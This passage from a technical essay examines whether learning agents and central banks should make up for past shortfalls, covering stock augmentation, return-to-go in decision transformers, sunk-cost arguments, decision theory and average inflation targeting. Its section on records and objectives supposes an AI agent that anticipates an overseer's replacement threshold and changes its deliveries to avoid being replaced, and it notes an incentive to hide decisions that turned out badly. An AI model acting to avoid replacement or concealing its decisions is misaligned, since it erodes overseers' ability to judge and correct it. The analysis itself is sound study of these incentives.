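The advantage disappears if the same utility applies to single steps or to the average across episodes. Each step yields nothing of one kind, so the smaller amount is always 0 and every agent scores 0 per step. Across episodes, an agent that tosses a coin on the second step averages 4 of each kind, so it scores 4 without a record. The record adds 2 points here only because each episode's total has to be balanced. Vamplew and Foale note that in other tasks, an objective for the average can also require a record.

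### When the agent can no longer see its rewards

As section 1 described, Vamplew and Foale object that such agents need rewards after deployment. Extra sensors can supply these rewards only in some cases. For example, designers who train a robot in a simulator can calculate its reward from variables that nobody can measure in the physical world. Sensors can also fail, and the robot might then still see its surroundings but be unable to tell how far behind it is.

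The suggested remedy, a learned reward model, should be easier to build here than in many other cases. Designers often have to infer rewards from human preferences or demonstrations, but here they have the true rewards during training and can use them as examples. In the two-step task, though, the agent would work from the model's estimate of $(2,2)$, a record it never saw in training, so its behaviour may be unpredictable.

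An agent that can't see its rewards has to guess, even with a sensible policy, so its best policy is different. The risky route is worth 4 only to an agent that can respond to the first payment. Any other agent should take the safe route from section 1, which always scores 3.

Vamplew and Foale say that designers who know in advance that rewards will be missing should train the agent on the reward model instead of the true rewards. This works in their task, where the model predicts that the risky route will end at $(6,2)$ or $(2,6)$, which would score 2, and the agent learns to take the safe route.

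This advice can fail if designers also use the model to score the agent. Suppose the second step offers a third possible reward, $(2,2)$. The model now predicts a total of $(4,4)$, which scores 4, so the agent takes the risky route and then this reward. The true total is $(6,2)$ or $(2,6)$, which scores only 2. The error comes from applying a non-linear utility to an average. Designers could avoid it by using the model only for the agent's record and still scoring training runs with the true rewards.

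### Holding a total near a target

The most developed method for this kind of objective is *stock augmentation*, which Ávila Pires and colleagues extend from earlier work on avoiding risk. The agent observes its situation and its stock $c_t$, and updates the stock after each reward:

$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}.$$

The starting stock is minus the target, so without discounting, the agent that should deliver 40 units moves from −40 to −34 after delivering 6 units in a week.

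With discounting, a shortfall grows like a debt with interest. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the task lasts two weeks, so two deliveries of 10 have a discounted total of $10+0.9\times10=19$. The agent starts at −19. If it delivers 6 in the first week, its stock becomes $(-19+6)/0.9\approx-14.4$, so it needs to deliver 14.4 in the second. Making up the missing 4 units a week later takes 4.4 units, because later deliveries count for less. If the agent could wait ten weeks, it would need about 11.5.

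The stock gives the agent all it needs to know about past rewards because of the identity

$$c_0 + G_0 = \gamma^t\,(c_t + G_t),$$

where $G_0$ is the return from the start and $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onward. The left side is the final miss. On the right, the agent knows $c_t$, and only $G_t$ is still undecided. Two agents in the same situation with the same stock therefore face the same problem, even if one had a bad week followed by a good one and the other had two average weeks.

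Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policies that use the entire history can do no better than memoryless policies, which use only the current augmented state (the situation and the stock). This matters in practice because standard methods search for memoryless policies, and learning policies that depend on whole histories can be intractable.

One condition is that the factor $\gamma^t$ must not change which outcomes are better. If the agent minimises its distance from the target, the ranking stays the same, since $|\gamma x| = \gamma|x|$. If the agent has to beat the target by at least 5 units, the ranking can change, because discounting shrinks the difference but not the 5-unit margin. For discounted tasks with no fixed end, the proof also requires a limit on how steeply the score can change. Distance from the target satisfies that limit. Squared distance does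 not, but the method still covers it in tasks of fixed length.

The scoring function also determines whether the agent has to give back a surplus. Let $x$ be the final stock, negative if the agent fell short. If the score is $-|x|$, an agent that is 4 units ahead should try to lose 4. If the score is $\min(x,0)$, the agent can keep its surplus because only shortfalls count. Ávila Pires and colleagues compare this second case to hunger, since an animal eats to stop being hungry but doesn't try to become hungry again once it is full. In the machine example, the customer needs at least 40 units, so the second score fits better.

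Designers can turn either score into an ordinary reward for each step. Without discounting, the reward is the change in the score,

$$f(c_{t+1}) - f(c_t),$$

where $f$ is the scoring function. With $f(x)=-|x|$ and a target of 40, the agent earns 1 for each unit until it has delivered 40 and loses 1 for each unit after that. The rewards for an episode add up to the final score minus the starting score, and the starting score is fixed. A standard training method can therefore produce an agent that compensates, as long as the agent can see its stock.

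### Results in gridworlds and Pong

To test the method, Ávila Pires and colleagues adapted a learning algorithm for video games and gave it the stock as an extra input. The first test used a grid of 16 cells, in which one corner gave a reward of 2 and another gave −1. They set each trained agent target totals between −8 and 7 by changing only the starting stock. The average miss was 0.15 or less for every target.

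Discounting made some of these targets impossible to hit exactly. When asked to repeat totals they had already achieved, agents came within about 0.03 every time. In a second grid, each step of delay halved a reward's value, so agents reached small targets by waiting before they collected the reward.

Nothing in these two grids happened by chance, so the results show that an agent can count towards a total but give little evidence of how well it recovers from bad luck. Pong is a harder test, because the agent plays against an opponent who also scores. The agent had to finish with a particular difference between the two scores, after discounting, instead of trying to win by as much as possible, as a player normally would.

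| Target | Average result | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The agent came close to every target except 4, and Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect this is because its training data contained too few useful examples of high scores.

They also had to shorten the games from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. The agent acted 15 times a second with $\gamma=0.997$, so a point scored after 25 seconds changed the discounted total by 0.32, and a point after a minute by 0.07. To make up for one point lost at the start, the agent would have needed about 3 points after 25 seconds or 15 after a minute. A designer who wants an agent to make up for shortfalls over a long task should therefore avoid heavy discounting.

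Experience gathered under one record of the past may not help under another, as Section 1 mentioned. The Pong experiment largely avoided this problem. The ball moves the same way whatever the agent's stock is, so the researchers could copy each recorded move and give the copy a different stock. They could not reproduce their results without this step.

Another grid experiment tested a one-sided target, in which the agent had to collect at least a given amount and finish quickly. The penalty for each unit of shortfall was 50 times the penalty for a step. Agents asked for at least 3 collected 3.62 on average. When the researchers raised the shortfall penalty to 500 times the step penalty, the average rose to 5.83, although the change should have made little difference to the best policy. They attribute the excess to small errors in the agent's predictions, which the larger penalty magnified.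 Designers who try to rule out shortfalls with a very large penalty may get an agent that collects far more than they asked for.

### Return-to-go

A simpler compensation rule has been in use since Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on recorded runs of a task. The network learns to predict the next action from recent situations, actions and a number called the *return-to-go*. During training, this number is the reward that the recorded run went on to collect. When the trained agent runs, its user chooses a target, and a program subtracts each reward from it as it arrives. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) gives the formula

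$$\hat R_t = R^{\text{target}} - \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} r_i.$$

This is the undiscounted stock with its sign reversed. If the target is $x^*$ in each of $T$ weeks, the return-to-go can also be written as

$$\hat R_t = (T-t+1)\,x^* + S_{t-1},$$

which is the planned amount for the remaining weeks plus the accumulated shortfall. After a first week of 6, the agent's instruction for the other three weeks is 34 instead of 30. Nobody has to train the agent to compensate, because the subtraction raises the request automatically.

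The original design gave the network a series of past return-to-go values. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that in theory only the latest value matters. The difference between two successive values is a past reward, which adds nothing useful to what the agent already knows from its observations and actions. The paper's version uses only the latest value, which shortens the network's input by a third, and it performed better than the original.

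The rule works only if the agent responds to that number. Chen and colleagues found that requested and achieved totals were highly correlated, and matched almost perfectly in Pong and in two simulations of moving robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. Later tests by Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, were less favourable. They requested scores across the whole range of several robot tasks, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score. The decision transformer typically missed the requested score by about 21 points, and in HalfCheetah its behaviour barely changed with the request.

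Some of these misses may have occurred because most of the datasets had no expert runs to imitate. But on the datasets that had them, the typical miss was still 17 to 20 points. An agent like this can have an accurate record of its shortfall and do almost nothing about it.

Yang and Zhang reduced the typical miss to 9 points. They trained a second network to estimate how much reward each action would lead to, and penalised the agent whenever asking for a higher total led it to choose an action with a lower estimate. Two other methods used such estimates to push the agent towards the most valuable actions, and they missed by 33 and 34 points on average. Those agents tended to pursue high scores even when asked for low ones. Training for the highest possible score can therefore make an agent worse at hitting a chosen total.

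Chance causes a different problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an agent that receives a high request in a random environment favours actions with a chance of a very high result over actions with a high average. Suppose one conveyor always delivers 10 units a week, and another delivers 14 half the time and nothing otherwise. In the recorded runs, every week of 14 came from the second conveyor. An agent that needs 20 units in two weeks and delivered 6 in the first will request 14, imitate those runs and choose the second conveyor. It ends with either 20 or 6, so it misses by 7 on average. An agent that used its stock to minimise the expected miss would choose the first conveyor and end with 16, a miss of 4.

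Many users of decision transformers aren't trying to hit a particular total. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes the usual practice as setting the initial return-to-go above the highest theoretically possible return, to encourage the agent to score as high as it can. Rewards are still subtracted from this target as the agent earns them, but the target is out of reach from the start, so it serves only as an instruction to do well.

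*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025), a paper on a system that decides about notifications, replaces the subtraction with a prediction of the reward still to come, based on the history so far. The designers choose how ambitious the request should be relative to that prediction. They wanted to keep requests close to returns the system could plausibly achieve. Under the original rule, a poor start raises the request for the remaining steps by the full amount of the shortfall. The prediction isn't tied to the original target and may even fall after a poor start, so the system can aim for a good result from then on without trying to recover what it missed.

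## The case for judging only what comes next

Neither argument for compensation applies to every task. Suppose the agent earns 20 points for each unit the warehouse delivers and loses $x^2$ points for delivering $x$ units in a week. The tenth unit increases the loss by 19 points and the eleventh by 21, so the agent should stop at 10. This is still true after a bad first week. If the agent delivered 6 units in the first week, delivering 14 in the second earns $280-196=84$ points, while delivering 10 earns 100. Compensating loses 16 points and brings no benefit, because in this example nobody needs a particular total or planned around the extra deliveries.

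### Why past misses drop out of an additive score

Let $C$ be the reward an agent has collected so far, $s$ its present state and $F$ the reward still to come. If the score is the sum of the two, then for any policy $\pi$ that the agent might follow from now on,

$$E[C+F\mid \text{history},\pi]=C+E[F\mid s,\pi].$$

The agent can no longer change $C$, so $C$ is the same for every policy, and the best policy is whichever one maximises $E[F\mid s,\pi]$. Two agents in the same state therefore have the same best continuation, even if one is 4 units behind and the other has never missed. Discounting multiplies $F$ by a positive number, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

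The proof assumes that the score is a sum of each period's reward, and that no period's reward depends on what earlier periods earned. It also assumes that the present state contains everything about the past that affects the agent's options and their results. Showing that the agent should have *planned* from the start to ignore shortfalls requires a third assumption, that no earlier reward depended on what people expected the agent to do later.

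Each argument for compensation relies on a case where one of these assumptions doesn't hold. For the customer whose machine needs 40 units, the total value of the deliveries isn't the sum of a separate value for each week, because the value of this week's deliveries depends on how many units came before.

In the monetary argument, the central bank's loss is still a sum of separate penalties for each period. Once the shock in section 2 has passed, the proof applies, and the bank does best to stop compensating. But inflation in the first period depended on what firms expected the bank to do in the second, so earlier rewards did depend on later plans. Svensson's argument and the argument about zero interest rates also drop the assumption that earlier rewards are independent of later plans, because both depend on what people expect of the bank.

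Section 1 also described an agent that always delivers one unit fewer than it aims for, without noticing. Its accumulated shortfall helps because it reveals this bias, which the present state leaves out.

A forward-looking agent may still deliver 14 units after a bad week. If the missed deliveries have left customers so short of stock that every unit now earns 28 points, 14 is the best amount. The agent would deliver the same amount if demand had risen for any other reason, because its decision depends on current demand and not on the shortfall itself.

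### Sunk costs

Economists have long reasoned this way about money and effort that nobody can recover. Jevons wrote in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871) that "in commerce bygones are for ever bygones". If nobody could find a use for the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship, it would be worth no more than some of its materials, however much labour had gone into it. But the first Atlantic telegraph cable was for a time worth far more than it had cost. The Federal Reserve, which returned to a forward-looking rule in 2025, has also called its own past misses "bygones".

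*The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* (Doody, 2020) gives a test for whether someone is honouring a sunk cost. Suppose you paid 100 dollars for an opera ticket but, on the night, would rather stay at home. You are honouring the cost if you go anyway but would have stayed at home if you had found the ticket in the street. The agent that delivers 14 units in the opening example is also honouring a sunk cost by this test, because it would have delivered 10 if the same Monday had followed a good week.

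The customer's machine is different because the customer still has the first week's 6 units, and 34 more will complete the machine. The sunk-cost argument therefore doesn't count against a target for a total that somebody needs, though it does count against an agent that makes up for a miss only because the miss happened.

In *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends some of the behaviour usually called honouring sunk costs. According to Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004), Kelly argues that an action's value depends partly on what happens afterwards, so a present act can redeem a past one. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes one of his examples, in which someone might prefer that other people's significant sacrifices for a goal not be in vain.

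Kelly's idea could support finishing the customer's machine, since that would give the first week's work a purpose. It is harder to apply to separate weekly quotas, because delivering 14 units this week doesn't make last week's 6 more useful.

### Hammond's decision trees

Decision theorists have argued about a more general question, which is whether anything an agent has left behind can be a reason for what it does next. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, sets out a theory from 1988 that represents decisions as trees. At some points in a tree the agent chooses a branch, and at others chance does. Each path ends in a consequence. A *behaviour norm* $\beta(T,n)$ lists the acceptable choices at point $n$ of tree $T$. Hammond wants the norm to cover every possible finite tree and to meet two further conditions:

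- **Consistency:** $\beta(T(n),n')=\beta(T,n')$, where $T(n)$ is the part of the tree from $n$ onwards and $n'$ is any choice in it. An agent that has reached $n$ can treat the rest of the tree as a new problem and get the same recommendations.
- **Consequentialism:** if two trees offer the same possible consequences, with the same probabilities, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.

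Hammond proves that an agent meeting these conditions acts on a single ranking of prospects, and that the ranking satisfies *independence*. This means that if two plans share a chance of the same result, that shared chance cannot affect which plan is better. If small changes in probability also don't cause sudden changes in the agent's behaviour, the agent maximises expected utility.

Whether consistency rules out compensation depends on how the designer describes the consequences. If the consequences include only the deliveries still to come, the problem after a week of 6 is identical to the problem after a week of 10, and the agent must act the same way in both. If they include the two-week total, delivering 10 now leads to 16 in one case and 20 in the other. The problems are then different, and an agent that delivers 14 after the bad week breaks none of Hammond's conditions.

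Hammond accepts this. For example, if an earlier resolution matters ethically, the description of the consequences should include the resolution and whether the agent kept it. The AI model Claude Opus 5 makes the same point about regret and sunk costs in a summary of the theory, published in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026). Hammond called it a very good summary of the most important parts.

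An opponent could object that a theory this flexible rules nothing out. Hammond admits that consequentialism becomes a tautology if anything can count as a consequence, and would prefer people to argue about which consequences to count. The useful question for a designer is then whether to count the accumulated shortfall.

Independence is also a different property from additive reward. Independence lets an agent ignore what might have happened but didn't, whereas additive reward lets it ignore what did happen. For example, an agent that minimises the expected squared difference between its total and a target satisfies independence but still needs to know how far behind it is.

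### Risks already borne and plans already made

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that a rational agent need not ignore what might have happened. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells one of Machina's examples. A mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. She tosses the coin, and Abigail wins.

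If the mother now treated this as a new decision, she would want to toss the coin again after every toss and would never hand over the treat. Instead she gives it to Abigail, because Benjamin has had his chance. On Machina's view, a risk someone has already borne can still count after it has passed.

This makes the past relevant, but it doesn't mean that losses should be repaid. The mother's reason for not compensating Benjamin is that he lost the toss. If she had a level target for treats, she would give him the next one.

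Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes. Once the description includes that difference, she can choose by looking only at the outcomes still open to her. Similarly, if one customer went short last week and equal treatment matters, a designer could include equal treatment in the agent's objective.

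The philosopher Edward McClennen defended agents that are guided by their earlier plans. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will want later and considers only plans it expects to carry out. A *resolute* agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and keeps to it because it was the plan. McClennen (1990) argues in *The feasibility of resolute choice* that sophistication can leave an agent worse off whatever happens. The agent may pay someone to act on its behalf when it could have done better by acting for itself.

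The central bank in section 2 has a similar problem. It loses less if it can resolve to carry out the later deflation and firms believe it will.

For McClennen, the agent's reason to act is its plan, so the size of the shortfall matters only if the plan refers to it. After a week in which it delivered 6 units instead of 10, a resolute agent will deliver 14 if it planned to make up any missed units, but 10 if it planned to deliver 10 every week whatever happened.

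McClennen discusses the objection that agents can resolve to follow a plan but cannot carry out that resolution, because when the time comes they will choose as though they were starting from that point. One possible answer is that adopting a plan removes the ability to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible because people with plans can still change course. Odysseus could have himself tied to the mast, but a sailor without a rope doesn't have that option.

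Gustafsson also argues that having chosen a plan is not in itself a reason to stick to it. The reasons for the plan may no longer apply, leaving only the fact that the agent once chose it.

Gustafsson makes the connection with sunk costs through a *money pump*, a series of trades that exploits someone whose preferences run in a circle. Suppose you prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. You start with A, swap it for C, swap C for B, and then pay a little to swap B for A. You have paid for something you could have kept for free. But by the last trade you can no longer keep A for free, so Gustafsson treats that lost opportunity as a sunk cost. Paying at that point can be reasonable, even though the whole series of trades was a mistake.

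*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online post, objects that this reasoning works only for agents without memory. But under Gustafsson's principle, whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree the agent can still reach. The agent can still remember every miss and use those memories to predict how often a conveyor will jam, but it can't count a lost opportunity as a reason for or against what it does now.

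*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (Thoma, 2018) challenges a different principle, the independence condition at the core of expected utility theory. Thoma thinks the most compelling argument for that condition is that agents whose preferences violate it end up badly off by their own standards in some series of choices. Thoma replies that an agent may care about the risks it faces for their own sake, and not only about how things turn out, in which case its choices don't show that it is irrational.

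Designers can avoid much of this dispute, because they decide what the agent aims for. Vestin's central bank doesn't need resolve, because its objective already includes the price level. A designer who wants an agent to compensate for shortfalls can likewise include the total in its objective. Neither Machina's argument nor McClennen's gives an agent with separate weekly targets a reason to make up for a miss just because it happened.

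### An agent's record and its objective

A rate target can seem to excuse an agent's past shortfalls. An agent that delivered 6 units last week has the same target this week as one that delivered 10, and the target never rises for an agent that misses it every week.

An agent uses its objective only to choose its next action. The people who oversee it can still act on its record of past actions and results by retraining it, replacing it or restricting what it may do. Similarly, an investor can write off a bad investment and still dismiss the manager who made it.

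An overseer can learn more from a record of a shortfall than from a debt added to the agent's next target. Suppose an agent with a weekly target of 10 units falls 4 short. The debt is the same whether a conveyor jammed or the agent scheduled the work badly, but a record can include the cause. The overseer can then repair the conveyor or retrain the agent, and neither remedy requires 14 units the following week. Leaving the debt out of the objective also avoids giving an agent that is behind a reason to gamble on catching up.

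But overseers can misread a record. Doody cites research in which people judged decisions by their results even when they knew the full basis for each decision. An overseer who did this might replace an agent that had chosen well but been unlucky.

Relying on the overseer also shifts the memory of past misses from the agent to the overseer, and the agent may still respond to what the overseer remembers. Doody's explanation of why people honour sunk costs suggests how. People usually can't see how others make decisions, so they judge others by results when choosing whom to work with. That gives everyone a reason to hide decisions that turned out badly, and continuing a project can hide that starting it was a mistake.

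This would explain why people feel bound by some sunk costs and not others. Someone who made what now looks like a bad decision to buy a 100-dollar opera ticket may feel they ought to use it. Someone who got the ticket because a clerk mistook it for a 100-dollar bill when giving change has lost just as much, but made no such decision and feels no such pressure.

Doody is writing about people. An AI agent would have a similar reason only if it could predict the overseer's review and its objective counted what happened afterwards. Suppose that both are true, and that the overseer replaces any agent that delivers fewer than 40 units in four weeks. In the opening example, an agent earns $20x-x^2$ points a week, which equals $100-(x-10)^2$. After a first week of 6, the cheapest way to reach 40 is to deliver $11\tfrac13$ units in each remaining week. Compared with delivering 10, this costs

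$$3\times\left(\tfrac43\right)^2\approx5.3$$

points. If replacement would cost the agent more than that, it should make up the whole shortfall, even though its objective contains no debt. The overseer could weaken this incentive by judging how the agent made its decisions, without setting a fixed threshold for the total. If the agent's objective ended before the review, the incentive would disappear.

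An overseer can also recreate the debt by adding last week's missing units to this week's order. The agent itself has a rate target, but the agent and overseer together have a level target, much like the combination of the decision transformer in section 3 and the program that sets its requests.

Even so, it matters who keeps the total of past shortfalls. A human overseer can consider each shortfall before adding it to the next order. If the customer has already bought the 4 missing units elsewhere, the overseer can leave them out without changing the agent's objective.

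## Rules that compensate only in part

An overseer compensates in part by adding some missed units to the next order and dropping others. A designer can also build partial compensation into the agent's objective. Section 3 gave one reason to do so: when uneven weeks and a short total both did harm, the agent did best to make up 3 of 4 missing units. Other reasons are that a customer may need a total only for the length of one order, some misses may not be worth reversing, and the agent's overseers may have caused others. Each reason suggests a different change to the level target, under which the agent aims at $x^*+S_{t-1}$ and a miss counts until the agent has made it up.

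### How long a miss counts

Under a *window* of $n$ weeks, the agent tries to keep the average of the latest $n$ weeks on target. It therefore aims at

$$a_t=x^*+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(x^*-x_{t-i}).$$

Under *decay*, old misses fade gradually. The agent keeps a balance $D_t$ and multiplies it each week by a factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

$$D_t=\delta D_{t-1}+(x^*-x_t),\qquad a_t=x^*+\delta D_{t-1}.$$

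Suppose the agent has been on target, delivers 6 units instead of 10 in week 1, and has no accidents after that. The table shows how many extra units it aims for under a four-week window and under a decay of one half. The result depends on whether the agent can deliver more than 10 units in a week.

| Extra units aimed for | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window, agent hits each aim | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
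| Window, agent delivers 10 a week | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Decay, agent hits each aim | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decay, agent delivers 10 a week | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

With decay, the agent makes up 2 of the missed units in week 2 and never makes up the other 2. This is the "half carried over" rule from section 1. With the window, it makes up all 4 in week 2. By week 5, the original miss is too old to count, but the 14 units delivered in week 2 still do, so the agent is 4 units ahead and delivers only 6. It makes up that shortfall in week 6, and the pattern repeats every four weeks.

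A designer can prevent this echo by keeping a list of misses and removing each one once the agent has made up for it or it is four weeks old. The designer can also divide the work into fixed blocks, such as one customer's order, and start each block with no shortfall, but then the agent won't make up for a miss in the last week of a block.

Economists use both decay and windows. Masek and Zemlicka use decay in *Average inflation targeting* and convert it into a window with the approximation $k=2/\xi-1$, where $\xi=1-\delta$ is the share of the balance that disappears each period. If half the balance disappears each period, the equivalent window is roughly three periods. They also report that Dobrew and colleagues found that a decaying average works substantially better than a plain one.

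Masek and Zemlicka treat the speed of repayment as a separate choice. Suppose the agent aims at $x^*+\phi D_{t-1}$, so that $\phi$ sets the speed. After a miss of 4, it repays a total of

$$\frac{4\phi}{1-\delta+\phi}.$$

If misses never fade ($\delta=1$), the agent repays 4 units at any speed. With a decay of one half, it repays 2 units at $\phi=\tfrac12$ but only 1.33 at $\phi=\tfrac14$, because more of the debt fades before the agent repays it. A designer who slows repayment to avoid uneven weeks may therefore also cancel part of the debt.

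### Average inflation targeting

Central banks know the window as *average inflation targeting*. Nessén and Vestin (2005), in *Average Inflation Targeting*, showed that such a target can change what people expect in a way that helps a bank unable to commit to its plans, much as a price-level target does. Svensson (2019), in *Monetary Policy Strategies for the Federal Reserve*, writes a version with a five-year window as the loss

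$$L_t=\mu(\bar\pi_t-\pi^*)^2+(1-\mu)(\pi_t-\pi^*)^2+(u_t-u_t^*)^2.$$

Here $\bar\pi_t$ is average inflation over five years, $\pi_t$ is inflation over the past year, and $u_t-u^*_t$ is the gap between unemployment and its sustainable rate. After two and a half years of low inflation, the bank would normally aim for inflation above its target for the next two and a half years. Svensson sees the design as a cautious step because a bank could later lengthen the window if it worked or return to annual targets if it didn't.

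The weight $\mu$ is easy to misread. Suppose the delivery agent minimises a similar loss one week at a time, with equal weights on its four-week average and its latest week. After a miss of 4, it chooses the number of extra units $z$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{z-4}{4}\right)^2+\tfrac12z^2,$$

which is $z=\tfrac{4}{17}$, or about a quarter of a unit. Averaging divides the miss by 4 before the loss squares it, so the average counts for little. To repay 2 units, the agent would need a weight of $\tfrac{16}{17}$ on the average. An agent that planned ahead would repay more, because extra units this week also raise the next three averages.

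The best length for the averaging window depends mainly on how people form expectations. In *Average Inflation Targeting and the Interest Rate Lower Bound*, Budianto, Nakata and Schmidt (2020) found that with rational expectations the best window is infinite, which makes the rule a price-level target, though a long finite window achieves most of the gain. In *Average Is Good Enough*, Amano, Gnocchi and colleagues (2020) assumed that three-quarters of the firms resetting their prices follow a backward-looking rule of thumb. Their best window was slightly under two years and worked almost as well as a price-level target. When the only shocks were cost-push shocks, the best window shrank to about two quarters, because the central bank had to push inflation down without much help from lower expected inflation.

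Budianto and colleagues also found that the best window becomes finite when people pay too little attention to the future. Masek and Zemlicka found that this inattention hurts long windows less if the bank returns to its target path gradually. They think the results differ because the bank in Budianto and colleagues' model returns to the path at once.

These results carry over to an AI agent only by argument. If its customers don't anticipate compensation, the economic reason for a long memory mostly disappears. The argument from totals in section 3 still applies, and it suggests that the agent's memory should cover the period over which somebody needs the total.

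The Federal Reserve did not specify an averaging window when it adopted its makeup strategy in 2020. Honkapohja and McClung (2023), in *On Robustness of Average Inflation Targeting*, warn that if the public doesn't know the window and has to learn how the economy works, inflation may not settle at the target.

### Compensating only after certain events

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, proposed in 2017 that the bank should compensate only for misses that occur while interest rates are at zero. According to Brookings' *Temporary price-level targeting*, the bank would keep its 2% inflation target at other times. Once rates had reached zero at date $t_0$, it would not raise them until average inflation since then was at least 2%. With time in years and $p_t$ the logarithm of the price level, the condition is

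$$p_t\ge p_{t_0}+0.02\,(t-t_0).$$

Meeting the condition would allow the bank to raise rates but not oblige it to. The bank would also consider the labour market and whether inflation was likely to stay on target.

Bernanke wanted to limit compensation because a permanent price-level target would make the bank react too strongly to temporary supply shocks. Suppose an oil shortage raises inflation to 3% for a year and reduces employment. With a price-level target, the bank then has to push inflation down to about 1% while employment is still weak. Lael Brainard, then a Fed governor, called this "a very unattractive feature" in a Federal Reserve (2017) speech.

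In the section 2 model, this kind of tightening is the right response to a cost-push shock, as long as firms expect it. Bernanke doubted that firms would fully expect it, because the policy would be painful to carry out.

Svensson recounts that Charles Evans, then president of the Chicago Fed, suggested a temporary price-level target in September 2010. Under his plan, which the Fed did not adopt, the Fed would have let prices catch up with a path that rose 3% a year from December 2007, then returned to aiming for 2% inflation.

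Bernanke, Kiley and Roberts (2019), in *Monetary Policy Strategies for a Low-Rate Environment*, tested such rules in the Fed's main model of the US economy, running 500 simulations for each rule with shocks drawn from 1970 to 2015. They measured the loss as the sum of the squared misses of inflation and output. All the rules in this table adjust interest rates gradually, and everyone in the simulated economy understands them.

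| Rule | Loss | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 20.7 | 1.0% |
| Price-level target at all times | 21.8 | 2.0% |
| Temporary target, all misses since rates hit zero | 12.6 | 2.3% |
| Temporary target, last three years only | 9.6 | 2.4% |
| Temporary target, last year only | 8.5 | 2.3% |

The shortest memory did best, possibly because it makes a large overshoot less likely. The permanent target did worse than no compensation. It made inflation steadier but output more variable. In many New Keynesian models, however, such as the one in section 2, steady prices and steady output occur together. How much to compensate therefore depends on which model describes the economy better.

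A designer could use a similar trigger for an AI agent. For example, the agent might add misses to its balance only while a supplier is on strike, and return to a rate target once it had made up for them. The trigger should pick out misses that are worth reversing. The simulations are little help in identifying those misses, because they concern the limits of interest rates.

### Ceilings and floors

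A designer can also limit the balance directly. With a ceiling of $\bar D$ and a floor of zero, the rule is

$$D_t=\min\bigl(\bar D,\ \max(0,\ D_{t-1}+x^*-x_t)\bigr),\qquad a_t=x^*+D_{t-1}.$$

The ceiling matters most after a long failure. If the warehouse closes for ten weeks, an agent with a full level target owes 100 units when it reopens and aims for 110. With a ceiling of 8, it aims for 18. Windows and decay also limit the debt. After the same closure, the agent would aim for 40 under the four-week window and about 20 under a decay of one half. A ceiling also restrains windup, the growth of stored error while an agent is at its limit. The drawback is that further misses add nothing to the debt once the agent reaches the ceiling.

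The floor raises the agent's average, because the agent makes up for shortfalls but doesn't deliver less after a surplus. Suppose accidents alternately make it deliver 4 units fewer and 4 units more than it aims for. With only the floor in place, it delivers 6 units one week, then aims for 14 and delivers 18 the next, which makes up the shortfall, and the cycle repeats. It averages 12 units a week. Under a rate target or an ordinary level target, its long-run average would be 10.

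Bernanke's plan has a similar asymmetry. He expected inflation to average about 2% over long periods, but in the simulations it averaged 2.3% or 2.4% under the temporary targets. A likely reason is that the bank makes up for low inflation that occurs while interest rates are at zero but never offsets a later overshoot.

A floor at zero is the wrong kind of asymmetry for a customer who needs at least 40 units. An agent that delivers 14 in the first week should be able to use the extra 4 to cover a later shortfall, but the floor discards them. The one-sided score from section 3 suits this customer better because it applies only to the final total.

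### Aspiration-based agents

A designer can also require only that the agent's expected total fall within an acceptable range. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) proposes such *aspiration-based* agents because an agent that maximises a badly specified score may take extreme actions. In one example, the agent is told to buy ten oranges or apples, in any mixture, for at most 1 euro each. It succeeds if its expected totals, before it starts, lie within the set its instructions allow. It can use the remaining freedom to choose safer actions.

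The online post *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* explains the method for a single quantity and an exact target. The agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each situation. Suppose it chooses an action whose range is $[\underline Q,\overline Q]$ and aims for an expected total of $E$. The action leads to a new situation, from which the agent can expect to add between $\underline V$ and $\overline V$. Its new aim is

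$$E'=\underline V+\lambda(\overline V-\underline V),\qquad \lambda=\frac{E-\underline Q}{\overline Q-\underline Q}.$$

The agent keeps its relative position in the range of possible expected totals, and the formula does not subtract what it has just received. For example, suppose the first week of a two-week task brings 6 or 14 units with equal probability, and the agent can deliver anything from 0 to 20 in the second. The possible expected totals run from 10 to 30, so a target of 20 is halfway along. The agent therefore aims for 10 in the second week, whatever happened in the first. Its total will be 16 or 24, which averages to the required 20.

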